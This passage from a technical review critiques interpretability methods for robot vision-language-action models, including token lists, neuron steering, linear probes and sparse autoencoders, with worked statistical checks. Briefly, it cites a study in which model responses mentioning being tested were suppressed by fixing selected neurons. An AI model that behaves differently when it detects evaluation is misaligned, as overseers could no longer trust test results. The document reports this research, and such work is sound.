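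Some of the neurons that Häon and colleagues picked for steering π0-FAST have opposite words on their token lists. One neuron in their "low" group has the list "low, high, low, high, High, LOW", where differences in spacing and capitals make the repeated words separate tokens. A neuron in their "high" group also has "low" and "LOW" on its list. These neurons may represent height in general rather than one end of the scale. Similarly, an OpenVLA neuron chosen for "up" has "Down" among its top five tokens. It is fair to call all of these neurons semantic, but we can't tell from that label which way they would push a robot arm.

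The opposite problem is that a concept can be spread over several neurons without ranking high on any of their lists, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal it. Suppose that, in a toy model with two-entry vectors, "slow" has the row $(1, 0)$, kitchen words have $(0, 1)$ and outdoor words have $(0, -1)$. One neuron has the value vector $(0.3, 1)$ and another has $(0.3, -1)$. Kitchen words top the first neuron's list and outdoor words top the second's, each with a score of 1, while "slow" scores only 0.3 on both. If both neurons have an activity of 1, together they add $(0.6, 0)$, which raises the score of "slow" by 0.6 and leaves the scores of the other words unchanged.

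Feng and colleagues' results suggest that real concepts can be this scattered. Between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on model and benchmark, but at most 1.4% did when they held 5,000 selected neurons at their average activity outside the test sentences. They also print parts of three token lists. One contains "test, testing, tests", but another contains "fortunately, refuse, avoid", which a search for test-related words would have missed. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker than sparse autoencoders at separating concepts spread over several neurons. Projecting the layer's whole output doesn't easily solve this, because in the text models it was harder to interpret than single neurons.

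A list of tokens can also only contain entries that exist in the vocabulary, and many concepts have no single entry. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1, as Lincroft and colleagues note, and "full to the brim", a useful concept for a robot, will never appear as one token. Häon and colleagues chose PaliGemma and π0 for their comparison because PaliGemma's vocabulary is larger than Llama 2's and its tokens are easier to interpret. OpenVLA's lists for "up" include fragments such as "oks", "cker" and "pto". Vocabulary may also explain part of the difference between Geva and colleagues' two text models. The Wikipedia model, where annotators matched more tokens to patterns, has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, while GPT-2 has 50,257 words and pieces of words. PaliGemma and π0-FAST share a vocabulary, so its size can't bias the comparison between them, but OpenVLA's smaller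 vocabulary could easily make it seem to have fewer concepts than π0-FAST.

### People find patterns

Annotators can miss patterns that require special knowledge to recognise, such as a list of European villages near rivers, so Geva and colleagues think their own counts are too low. People also find patterns that aren't there. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in logit-lens output for their own prompts. One of them was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from such findings.

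False patterns can hide a real loss. Suppose that a share $s$ of neurons has a real semantic pattern, and that annotators see one in a share $c$ of the remaining neurons. The observed rate is

$$r = s + (1-s)\,c$$

With $c = 0.3$, a fall in the true share from 50% to 40% appears as a fall from 65% to 58%, which is 7 percentage points instead of 10. Correcting for this requires an estimate of $c$, obtained by having the same people read lists with no real pattern under the same conditions.

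There are two obvious ways to make such lists, and they test different things. Shuffling tokens among the real lists keeps the same tokens but breaks up their combinations. Multiplying random vectors by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did, is stricter in one respect, because it preserves coherence that comes from the matrix rather than the neuron, which shuffling removes. For example, the rows for "up" and "Up" probably point in similar directions, so a random vector that favours one is likely to favour the other. A still stricter version would use random vectors whose entries are correlated in the same way as those of the real value vectors.

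Some tokens seem to appear regardless of the neuron. "Increa" and "accla" appear on two lists with no recognisable pattern, one from layer 3 of PaliGemma and one from layer 14 of π0-FAST. "Shenan" is on the same π0-FAST list and on the list of a neuron chosen for "high". The rows for these truncated words may score well with many vectors. Subtracting each token's average score over all neurons before ranking would remove most of this effect.

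A keyword search can find matches by chance. Häon and colleagues count 352,255 value vectors in OpenVLA, whose vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the average token appears on about $352{,}255 \cdot 5 / 32{,}000 \approx 55$ top-five lists. Finding a neuron with "up" on its list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept. Häon and colleagues also found several lists consisting entirely of variants of "up". These are much stronger evidence, though not as strong as they look, because the variants have similar rows and so tend to appear on the same lists.

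Annotators should also not know which model a list came from, which requires both hiding the labels and leaving the action entries out of the ranking. Some lists should come from random vectors, mixed in without warning. Two people should read each list independently so that their agreement can be measured.

Automated readers need controls too. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained small neural networks to predict the answers to simple questions from a language model's activations. For object colours, the correct answer was among the network's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. When Nadaf shuffled the answers, so that the activations could no longer help with new objects, the same kind of network scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, so a high score does not show that the activations contain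 the colour.

### Robot models without action tokens

Even for the original π0, one could multiply the value vectors in the vision-language part by PaliGemma's unembedding matrix. The resulting lists of tokens might be readable, and comparing them with PaliGemma's could show whether the value vectors had kept their directions. But they would not show what the neurons contribute to a movement, because the action expert doesn't use that matrix.

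Interpretability tools for language models rely on properties of text models, some of which VLAs lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven of these properties as cautions, labelled A1 to A7, and identifies which cautions apply to each of seven types of VLA architecture. Depending on the type, between two and six of the properties are missing. Some tools remain safe to use, some need a small adaptation and some need re-engineering. A tool will usually keep producing plausible numbers after its assumptions have failed.

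The properties include one residual stream, one unembedding matrix, layers of a uniform kind, one pass through the network per output, and a target token that one can check. The two π0 models compare on these points roughly as follows:

| Property | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream | yes, in the language model | no, the action expert has its own |
| One unembedding matrix | yes, for words and actions | none for actions |
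| Uniform layers | yes, in the language model | no, the expert's layers are smaller |
| One pass per output | one per token, but many tokens per movement | ten steps per block of actions |
| Target token to check | yes, but a code may have no nameable meaning | no |

Token projection depends mainly on the first two rows, so it is defensible for π0-FAST. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues likewise say that findings on language models don't simply carry over to vision-language-action models, partly because these combine transformers with diffusion-type action heads.

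Other methods don't need a vocabulary. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies activation patching to the action expert of π0.5 and to the corresponding part of GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA. It measures how the action changes, rather than how a word's rank changes. This may still not be enough to judge an intervention, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore requires closed-loop tests, in which the robot carries out its actions and responds to the results.

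### Vectors that work but cannot be read

An unreadable list is weak evidence that a concept is missing, as Nadaf's main experiment shows. It tested six text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. For each task, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. Adding a multiple of this difference, called a function vector, to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task without examples.

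In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model that Nadaf tested, steering with the function vector produced the correct answer in more than 10% of cases, even though that answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in no more than 10% of cases at any layer. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens 5.6%. Nadaf had expected the opposite pattern, with the lens succeeding and the vector failing, but only 3 combinations fit it. Both methods exceeded the 10% threshold in 58 combinations, and neither did in one.

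Some of this gap is probably due to scoring rather than to hidden information, because the two scores measure different things. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens (five for capitals), while the lens score checks only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so if the steered model gave the right capital immediately, the lens would have to find it there. But after steering, Nadaf found at most 7.8% readability for capitals in this model at any layer. Most of the correct answers probably came later than the first token, or in a form that the lens score didn't count.

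Nadaf also tried stronger ways of reading the answer. A simplified tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each entry of a vector, made only 1 of the 14 cases that were unreadable in that analysis readable. This lens cannot mix entries, so it could easily fail on a rotated representation. The main count has 10 unreadable cases. The small neural networks, with the shuffled control, recovered the answer in 5 of them, and no method found it in the other five.

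Another of Nadaf's results matters more for token lists and isn't affected by the scoring problem. Nadaf multiplied the function vectors themselves by the unembedding matrix, which is essentially what Häon and colleagues do with value vectors. Vectors for past tense, plurals and translation into Spanish could steer models with more than 90% accuracy, yet their lists contained tokens such as "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors work as instructions to later layers rather than as answers. This is plausible, since a vector that makes a model form plurals need not favour "dogs" over "chairs".

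A robot model might represent "carefully" in the same way, as a vector that changes how later layers plan a movement without making any word for care more likely. Its token list would be unreadable before and after robot training, so an annotator would mark it as meaningless both times. However, function vectors are averages over whole activations, not single neurons, and nobody has repeated this experiment on a VLA's value vectors.

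### What the method is good for

Token projection is still a sensible place to start, mainly because it needs no robot data. It can find a stop-sign neuron even in a model that has never been given an image of a street, whereas a method that learns from activations needs inputs that activate the neuron.

Readable lists also let researchers pick out a handful of neurons from several hundred thousand and make testable predictions about what they do. If the neurons with "slow" on their lists are related to speed, activating them should slow the arm more than activating other neurons does. Häon and colleagues made this comparison on a physical robot, setting six randomly chosen neurons to the same activity as the selected ones. The control would be stricter if the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones, as they did in Feng and colleagues' work, because the same change to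 the residual stream can have different effects early and late in the network. The random neurons' value vectors should also be similar in length to those of the selected neurons, since at a fixed activity a longer vector changes the residual stream more, whatever is on its list.

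## Activating concept neurons to change a robot's movement

Häon and colleagues overwrote neuron activations in OpenVLA and π0-FAST while the models were running, to test whether the words on a neuron's token list predict its effect on movement. Such an experiment can show that a neuron affects movement, but it is harder to show that the effect comes from the neuron's meaning, and harder still to show that the meaning came from the source VLM.

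### Choosing neurons and overwriting them

Häon and colleagues chose neurons in two ways. For the physical robot, they looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens of each value vector and kept the six vectors in which a keyword appeared most often. They searched for "low" to form the "low" group, and for both "slow" and "safe" to form the "slow" group, so the top tokens for three of the six "slow" neurons are about safety. The "fast" group likewise includes two neurons for "risk".

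For some of the simulations they used a nearest-neighbour method. Let $T_i$ be the five top tokens of neuron $i$. The method averages the unembedding rows $u_t$ of these tokens, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores:

$$e_i = \sum_{t \in T_i} \mathrm{softmax}(u_t \cdot w_i)\, u_t$$

It then groups neurons whose averages point in similar directions. To find the neurons for "up", it takes the group whose centre is closest in direction to the row for "up".

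The intervention itself is simple. Let $S$ be the set of chosen neurons and $\alpha$ a constant. Then the activity of neuron $i$ becomes

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } i \in S\\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the output of the feed-forward layer changes by

$$\Delta m = \sum_{i\in S} (\alpha - f_i(x))\, w_i$$

If a neuron's activity would have been 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 10, the layer adds an extra 9.5 times the neuron's value vector to the residual stream. The model's weights don't change, and the later layers process the altered stream as usual to produce action tokens. Because their activity is fixed, the chosen neurons no longer respond to the camera or the instruction. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies the same intervention to navigation models.

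### "Fast", "slow" and "up" in simulation

The simulations used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten multi-step tasks. Häon and colleagues picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons for "fast" and "slow" by hand, set them to six strengths between 2 and 20, and ran each task ten times per setting. The robot's hand moved 27.73% more on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups, and 148.54% more in the most extreme setting.

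This figure compares two interventions. The difference could come from the "fast" neurons speeding the arm up, from the "slow" neurons slowing it down, or from both groups slowing it by different amounts.

Häon and colleagues report ten matched comparisons, all significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419. These effect sizes are differences divided by the typical spread, so 1.419 is large and −0.091 is close to zero. The minus sign implies that the "slow" neurons produced slightly more movement in at least one comparison. If the spread is that of the paired differences, an effect of 0.091 needs about $(3.3/0.091)^2 \approx 1{,}300$ independent pairs to reach p < 0.001, but the experiment had only 1,200 runs per concept in total. The test may have counted individual time steps, which are not independent, or the effect size may use a different spread and the paired runs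 may have been nearly identical. The average difference is more informative than the p-values.

In a second simulation, Häon and colleagues activated neurons for "up" in the first half, the second half, or all of OpenVLA's layers. The average displacement was 0.007 for early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. They conclude that explicit representations of motion are concentrated in the last stages of the model.

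The late and full results are similar partly by construction. If the neurons are numbered from the first layer to the last, nine of the ten neurons listed for one full-model "up" group are in the second half of the model. The weak early result is ambiguous because early layers may represent "up" in a form that token lists do not reveal, in which case the method would have picked the wrong early neurons. The paper reports movement as Y-displacement, without a unit, but the vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is Z. Unless the axes were relabelled, the numbers describe horizontal movement.

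More movement need not mean better-controlled movement. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also recorded whether the robot completed its tasks. They used fixed-strength steering as a baseline for a method that adjusts the strength while the robot moves. These are their results for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long:

| Strength | Mean height, height steering | Success | Mean speed, speed steering | Success |
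|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.832 m | 58% | 11.3 cm/s | 58% |
| 5 | 0.816 m | 52.5% | 11.3 cm/s | 53.5% |
| 10 | 0.817 m | 51% | 11.1 cm/s | 44% |
| 20 | 0.723 m | 10% | 12.7 cm/s | 1.5% |

The aim was to raise the arm and speed it up. At activation strengths of 5 and 10, height and speed hardly changed. At 20, the arm moved somewhat faster, but it moved lower and almost never finished a speed-steering task. On a different set of simulated tasks, a strength of 20 raised average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, but the success rate fell from 40% to 14.9%.

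These results may understate what well-chosen neurons can do. For their own method, Babu and colleagues selected one set of ten neurons using the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward" together. If the fixed-strength runs used the same ten, they activated neurons for opposite directions at once. The fall in success still matters for interpreting the earlier simulation, which included a strength of 20 and measured how far the hand moved rather than whether the robot completed its task.

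### "Low" and "slow" on a physical robot

Häon and colleagues then steered π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model hadn't been trained on data from their set-up and couldn't do the two tasks, so they first fine-tuned it separately for each one. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices.

In the first task, the robot put a toy penguin in a basket. The training data had 75 demonstrations, 25 each with a low, medium and high path, all with the instruction "place penguin in basket". In the second task, the robot put a toy seal on a blue or white plate. The training data had 120 demonstrations at slow, medium and fast speeds, and the instructions mentioned the plate but not the speed. The model could therefore learn to move at different heights and speeds, but no label in this data linked those differences to words.

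The researchers set the activity of each group of six neurons to 10 and recorded ten runs per group. They compared these with runs that had no intervention, runs with six randomly chosen neurons set to the same strength, and runs with extra words in the instruction. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high", "fast" and random neurons made little difference. Adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating neurons.

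Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the model already treats its normal path as high and fast. This is possible, and they could check by comparing the unsteered runs with the three kinds of demonstration. If the unsteered arm moved at medium height, there would have been room to go higher.

The comparison with words is weaker than it looks because the modified instructions, "low place penguin in basket" and "slow safe place seal on blue plate", aren't normal English. The penguin model had also seen only one instruction during fine-tuning, which would have done little to make it respond to a new word. A fairer test would use natural phrasing and a model fine-tuned on varied instructions.

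In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions. Häon and colleagues ran every condition on the same camera images and calculated how far the steered actions would have moved the hand. The comparison is clean because every condition starts from the same situation at each step, but it can't show what would happen once slower movements changed what the robot saw, or whether the seal would reach the plate. Their project page has videos of the steered robot. One is captioned as showing the robot doing the task faster with the "fast" neurons active, although the measured "fast" actions resembled the unsteered ones.

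### Whether the effect depends on meaning

Häon and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that VLAs retain "structured, compositional semantics even after fine-tuning". The experiments support the narrower causal claim that setting certain neurons to 10 changes the actions. The researchers tested one concept at a time, so the results give no evidence about how concepts combine. The evidence on whether the neurons work through their meaning comes mainly from comparison with a random control, for which the researchers used a single set of six neurons throughout the evaluation.

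If one in five random sets of neurons would lower the arm as much as the "low" neurons did, a single random set would have an 80% chance of not lowering it that much. Running that set ten times gives a more precise estimate of its effect, but no information about other sets.

The random neurons probably also came from different layers than the concept neurons. PaliGemma's language model has 16,384 feed-forward neurons in each of its 18 layers. If the numbering runs from the first layer to the last, 21 of the 24 neurons in the four concept groups are in layers 15 to 17. A random set of six would have one neuron in those layers on average. In OpenVLA, "up" neurons in early layers did almost nothing, so random neurons in early layers might do little for reasons unrelated to meaning.

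A robot may also move low and slowly by default when disturbed. In Babu and colleagues' experiments, fixed steering at a strength of 20 was meant to raise the average height, but the height fell in all four LIBERO suites, by 11 centimetres in one and 1 to 2 centimetres in the others. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that when OpenVLA's internal vectors in early layers were replaced with imperfect reconstructions, the failed runs typically ended with the arm hardly moving. The UR5 results fit this pattern, since "low" and "slow" worked but "high" and "fast" didn't.

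If the effect were just a general disturbance, the random neurons should also have lowered or slowed the UR5's arm, and they didn't. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because there was only one random set, mostly from other layers. A general disturbance would be a much less plausible explanation if activating "high" neurons raised the arm and activating "low" neurons lowered it.

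The neurons could also change the robot's movement without using their meaning. One of the "slow" neurons has four action tokens among its top ten tokens, and one of the "fast" neurons has two. An "up" neuron in OpenVLA has an action token in second place. Activating such a neuron directly raises the scores of those action tokens, and the words ranked alongside them may play no part.

Leaving out these neurons would not remove the problem. The model mostly chooses between action tokens at the output, so a neuron can change the choice by giving them different scores, even if they all rank far below "slow". Suppose a neuron gives "slow" a score of 5, action token A 0.3 and action token B 0.1. At an activity of 10, and ignoring the final rescaling, the neuron raises A's score relative to B's by $10 \cdot (0.3 - 0.1) = 2$. This multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, or about 7.4, regardless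 of the score for "slow".

One can measure how much of the steering effect comes from the value vectors' direct contribution to the final scores by comparing the robot's actions in two runs. The first run adds that contribution without letting the later layers respond to it. The second lets them respond as well. If the arm slows down equally in both runs, the neurons act through a fixed preference for certain action tokens. That preference might be a learned connection between "slow" and small movements, but it might equally be a chance alignment between the value vectors and the directions that raise those tokens' scores.

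Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that they don't fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering. They also worry that a small fine-tuning dataset may make steering less effective, but defend using one because it let them control which variations the model had learned. This is a reasonable trade-off, since it's hard to test the effect of "low" neurons on a robot that has learned only one way to carry a penguin.

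### Directions found without words

Buurmeijer and colleagues steer robot models without asking which words a neuron promotes. They start from recordings in which the robot's position, orientation, gripper opening and next movement are known, and train a linear probe to predict each of these from the residual stream. For a residual vector $x$, the probe's reading is

$$\zeta = W^\top x + b$$

where $W$ (here the probe's weights, not the unembedding matrix) and $b$ come from training. If the reading exceeds a limit $\zeta_{\max}$, they add the smallest vector that brings it back:

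$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

For example, if $W = (3, 4)$, the reading is 10 and the limit is 5, then $u = -5 \cdot (3,4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Adding $u$ changes the reading by $3 \cdot (-0.6) + 4 \cdot (-0.8) = -5$, which brings it to the limit. If the reading is already within the limits, $u = 0$. By contrast, a value-vector intervention at a strength of 10 overwrites the neurons at every step, even when the arm is already low enough.

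The formula guarantees that the probe's reading stays within the limits, but not that the arm moves as intended. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore ran π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks, ten times each. They could hold the gripper open or closed almost perfectly while the robot still completed more than 90% of its tasks. They could also keep the hand above or below its starting height for 15 steps, with a modest drop in task success. They could reliably slow the robot down but had less success speeding it up, which they attribute to a lack of fast movements in the training data. This could also explain the results for the "fast" neurons on the UR5, if the fast demonstrations there were not clearly faster than the model's usual speed.

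They also varied the strength of the push at each layer. In π0.5, the actions changed smoothly as the strength rose. In OpenVLA, the gripper responded less cleanly, and hand rotation did not respond in a consistent order. A push of fixed size had less effect in later layers because the residual vectors there are longer. The ICML 2026 abstract describes OpenVLA's action features as poorly separable by linear methods and π0.5's as accurately recoverable. This contrast is sharper than in another version of the paper.

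This is better evidence of control than the UR5 tests provide, but it says almost nothing about whether concepts were inherited from pre-training. Any network that moves a robot arm has to compute the next movement somewhere, even if it starts from random weights and is trained without language data. The probes are trained on robot recordings to detect the quantities that describe this movement. PaliGemma's training didn't require it to represent how many degrees a gripper should turn in the next tenth of a second, so finding that quantity in π0.5 suggests that it came from robot training.

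Buurmeijer and colleagues study only states and actions, and leave object properties, spatial relations and task goals for later work. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) suggests that those might be different, since controlling how an arm moves doesn't automatically bring control over what it moves towards. In its experiments with OpenVLA-OFT, steering towards or away from a particular mug changed the robot's path and pace, but the robot still went to the white mug that came first in its task.

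Value-vector steering has an advantage here because its neurons are linked to words. If those links already existed in PaliGemma, and the same neurons slow a robot down through them, then something from the source VLM now helps control movement.

### A decisive steering test

Such a test would start with many random sets of neurons, each matching the concept set in the number of neurons, their layers and the lengths of their value vectors. The sets should also match in how far $\alpha$ is from the neurons' normal activity, since setting a neuron to 10 barely changes it if its activity is normally 9. If the "slow" neurons slow the arm more than all of 19 random sets do, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. Researchers could quickly screen hundreds of sets on the same images by calculating actions without executing them, as in the UR5 speed test. They could then let the robot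 execute the most informative ones and record task success.

Researchers should vary the activation strength in small steps, starting within the range that the neurons reach in normal operation. If a neuron represents speed, activating it should slow the arm gradually, well before the robot starts to fail. If activating it only disturbs the model in a general way, it is more likely to have no effect up to some strength and then ruin the task, which is roughly the pattern in the LIBERO-Long results above.

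Activating the neurons can't show that the robot normally uses them. Testing this requires removing their contribution, for instance by holding each neuron at its average activity, and then telling the robot to move slowly. If the robot slowed down for this instruction before the removal but not after, and still completes the task, the neurons helped it follow the instruction. If nothing changes, other neurons may serve the same function, or the chosen ones may affect movement only when artificially activated. The test requires a robot that already responds to "slowly", which the UR5 barely did when given the modified instructions.

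The last comparison is with the source VLM, PaliGemma, which has neurons at the same positions as those that slow π0-FAST. Three checks would show whether these neurons already represented "slow" before robot training: whether their lists contain the word, whether they become active for slow things, and whether activating them makes PaliGemma more likely to describe something as slow. One could also add their value vectors from PaliGemma to π0-FAST's residual stream at the same layers and see whether the arm slows down. If these vectors work as well as π0-FAST's own, robot training didn't create the direction, although it may have made the later layers respond to it.

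The word "slow" may have appeared in π0's original training instructions, which Häon and colleagues cannot access. OpenVLA's training data is public, so researchers could choose a word that its source VLM, Prismatic, has learned but that appears in none of the robot instructions.

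## Learned feature dictionaries: general concepts, memorised episodes and comparison with the source model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers describe a direction inside the model by the robot situations in which it is active, whereas a token list describes a neuron by the words it promotes. The SAE approach requires no vocabulary, so it also works on the action expert of π0.5. It can show that a robot model represents something like "gripper above the target", but not where that representation came from.

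### How an SAE is trained and labelled

Researchers run the VLA on robot recordings, save the residual vector $h$ at one layer, and train a small network to rebuild it from a few learned directions:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e (h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = D z + b$$

The matrix $W_e$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and training minimises the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. Suppose that "gripper closed" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "near the basket" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $(2.6, 0.8)$ is then 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, and a good SAE would output 2 and 1.

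To label a feature, a researcher looks at the camera images from the moments when it is most active. If the images come from several kitchens and all show the gripper closing on something thin, "pinch grasp" is a reasonable label.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, did this for π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, and OpenVLA fine-tuned on part of LIBERO. They used four layers of π0.5's PaliGemma part, four of its action expert and five of OpenVLA. Each PaliGemma dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 100 could be active at once. Before training the dictionaries, they averaged the residual vectors across all token positions, so each moment of a recording became a single vector.

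Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to be interpretable. They don't report how often people would find a pattern in random directions, so this rate needs the same caution as the counts of readable token lists. They say on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to one human concept. But when they trained seven SAEs from different random starts on the same activations, the top features of an example episode reappeared.

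### General and memorised features

A feature can be easy to interpret but useless outside one recording. Swann and colleagues use "memorised" for features that stay active through most of a single episode, or a few episodes in the same room. Other features activate briefly at the same kind of event in many episodes. For example, one LIBERO feature activates when the robot grasps or places an object, twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two.

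To sort thousands of features, they used four measurements: the share $c$ of episodes in which the feature is active, the average number $o$ of times it switches on in those episodes, its average strength $a$, and the length $\ell$ of its active stretches relative to the episode. They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic classifier. For LIBERO it is

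$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The results were:

| Model | Layers | Live features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | four PaliGemma layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID | four PaliGemma layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
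| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that most features are memorised and that larger, more varied datasets produce more general ones. The conclusion about datasets is plausible, but the classifier makes it hard to assess whether most features are memorised, especially for semantic concepts.

A LIBERO feature that switches on exactly once in every episode has $o = 1$ and $c = 1$. Unless the feature is unusually strong, its score before $\sigma$ is about $-0.5$, which gives a probability of 0.38. The classifier would therefore label it memorised even though it occurs in every episode. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give two examples that the classifier also labels memorised. One is a LIBERO feature that responds to the robot's starting position in 73% of episodes. The other is a DROID feature that responds to grasping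 a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic, and is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain "lid". The lid feature is the closest in this study to a concept that a robot might inherit from a VLM, but the classifier labels it memorised because lids are rare in the data and the feature stays on throughout the episode.

The comparison between datasets also depends on the classifier, because DROID has its own:

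$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-1.78 + 0.74\,o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,a - 1.04\,\ell)$$

The LIBERO formula gives the starting-position feature a 0.27 probability of being general. With the same four measurements, the DROID formula would give it 0.64, and it would count as general. A more lenient rule may be fair, since it is harder for a feature to be active in 73% of DROID's very different scenes than in 73% of LIBERO's similar ones. But part of the rise from 1.6% to 5.1% could come from the rule change. OpenVLA's low share is even harder to interpret, because its activations came from 10 tasks instead of LIBERO's 40, its classifier was fitted to π0.5, and Swann and colleagues name two different OpenVLA checkpoints in different parts of their paper.

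Swann and colleagues also tracked π0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID. Between 10,000 and 90,000 training steps, the median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 to 0.181. In a model trained with knowledge insulation, a method meant to protect the VLM's abilities, it was 0.206. These differences are tiny, and they call the evidence weak. Both π0.5 models in the table had also been trained with knowledge insulation, so the table can't show what happens without it.

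### Steering with features

To test a feature, Swann and colleagues added its direction $v$ to the residual stream at every token position, $h' = h + \alpha v$, from the tenth timestep of a LIBERO episode onwards. They tested two general features in PaliGemma's layer 5, on three tasks each. The first is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object, and adding its direction made the robot move to the correct object and hover there instead of grasping it. The second is normally active while the robot carries something to its goal, and adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

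These effects are more specific than a general slowing or lowering of the arm, so simple disturbance explains them poorly. But Swann and colleagues report no success rates for them, and they say that many features with clear labels had little or unpredictable effect when steered. They also steered with ten randomly chosen features per layer, in five episodes each, and measured how far this displaced the hand. The effect was largest in the first layer of the action expert, weaker in PaliGemma, and exactly zero in PaliGemma's last layer.

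This is probably due to π0.5's design. The expert uses keys and values that each PaliGemma layer computes from its input, so it never receives the last layer's output. A concept could be perfectly decodable from that output yet unable to affect the continuous actions. The table's PaliGemma totals still include the last layer as one of their four.

These figures come from the March 2026 version, which has no tests on a physical robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues later used SAE features on DROID hardware to steer which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction. That would be much closer to a test of semantic concepts than hovering is. Grant and colleagues also report that *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5 by suppressing features tied to task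 events, but could not achieve semantic steering through the feed-forward layers.

### Seventy-nine concepts in five models

The latest version of Grant and colleagues' study covers π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and two smaller VLAs, X-VLA and SmolVLA, in more than 420,000 robot episodes. An earlier version covered three models, one of them without language, in about 25,000 episodes. The latest version reports 79 distinct concepts related to motion, objects and space, such as "put", "open", "bowl" and "stove". The total is 82 if names that appear in two categories are counted twice.

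Grant and colleagues started from the concepts instead of the features. For each concept, they compared tasks that involve it with tasks that don't, and scored every feature by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar z_{\text{with}} - \bar z_{\text{without}}}{s} \times \text{freq}$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's average activity, $s$ its spread, and freq the share of samples in which it is among the 64 active features. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on how many names the researchers looked for.

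In π0.5, the top feature for each tabulated concept separated the LIBERO-10 tasks that involve the concept from those that don't with 100% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because LIBERO-10 has only ten tasks. Seven of them involve "put", and a feature whose activity varied randomly between tasks would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking those seven above the other three. In a dictionary of 8,192 such features, the larger of the sizes used for π0.5's expert, about 68 would do so. A feature for "stove" might also respond to the kitchen layout in which the stove appears, or to the place where the arm has to go.

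Removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% (SmolVLA) to 92% (OpenVLA-OFT) of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that several features carry each concept, but it could also mean that the robot didn't need the concept. In one suite, removing features chosen for their link to a concept left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while removing those chosen for their link to the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

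### Averaging over positions

If a dictionary captures what the robot uses, the robot should still work when the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the original activation $h$. Grant and colleagues tested SAEs that process each token position separately and SAEs that process the average of all positions and copy the result back to each one. These are the average success rates on LIBERO:

| Model | No SAE | Separate positions | Averaged positions |
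|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
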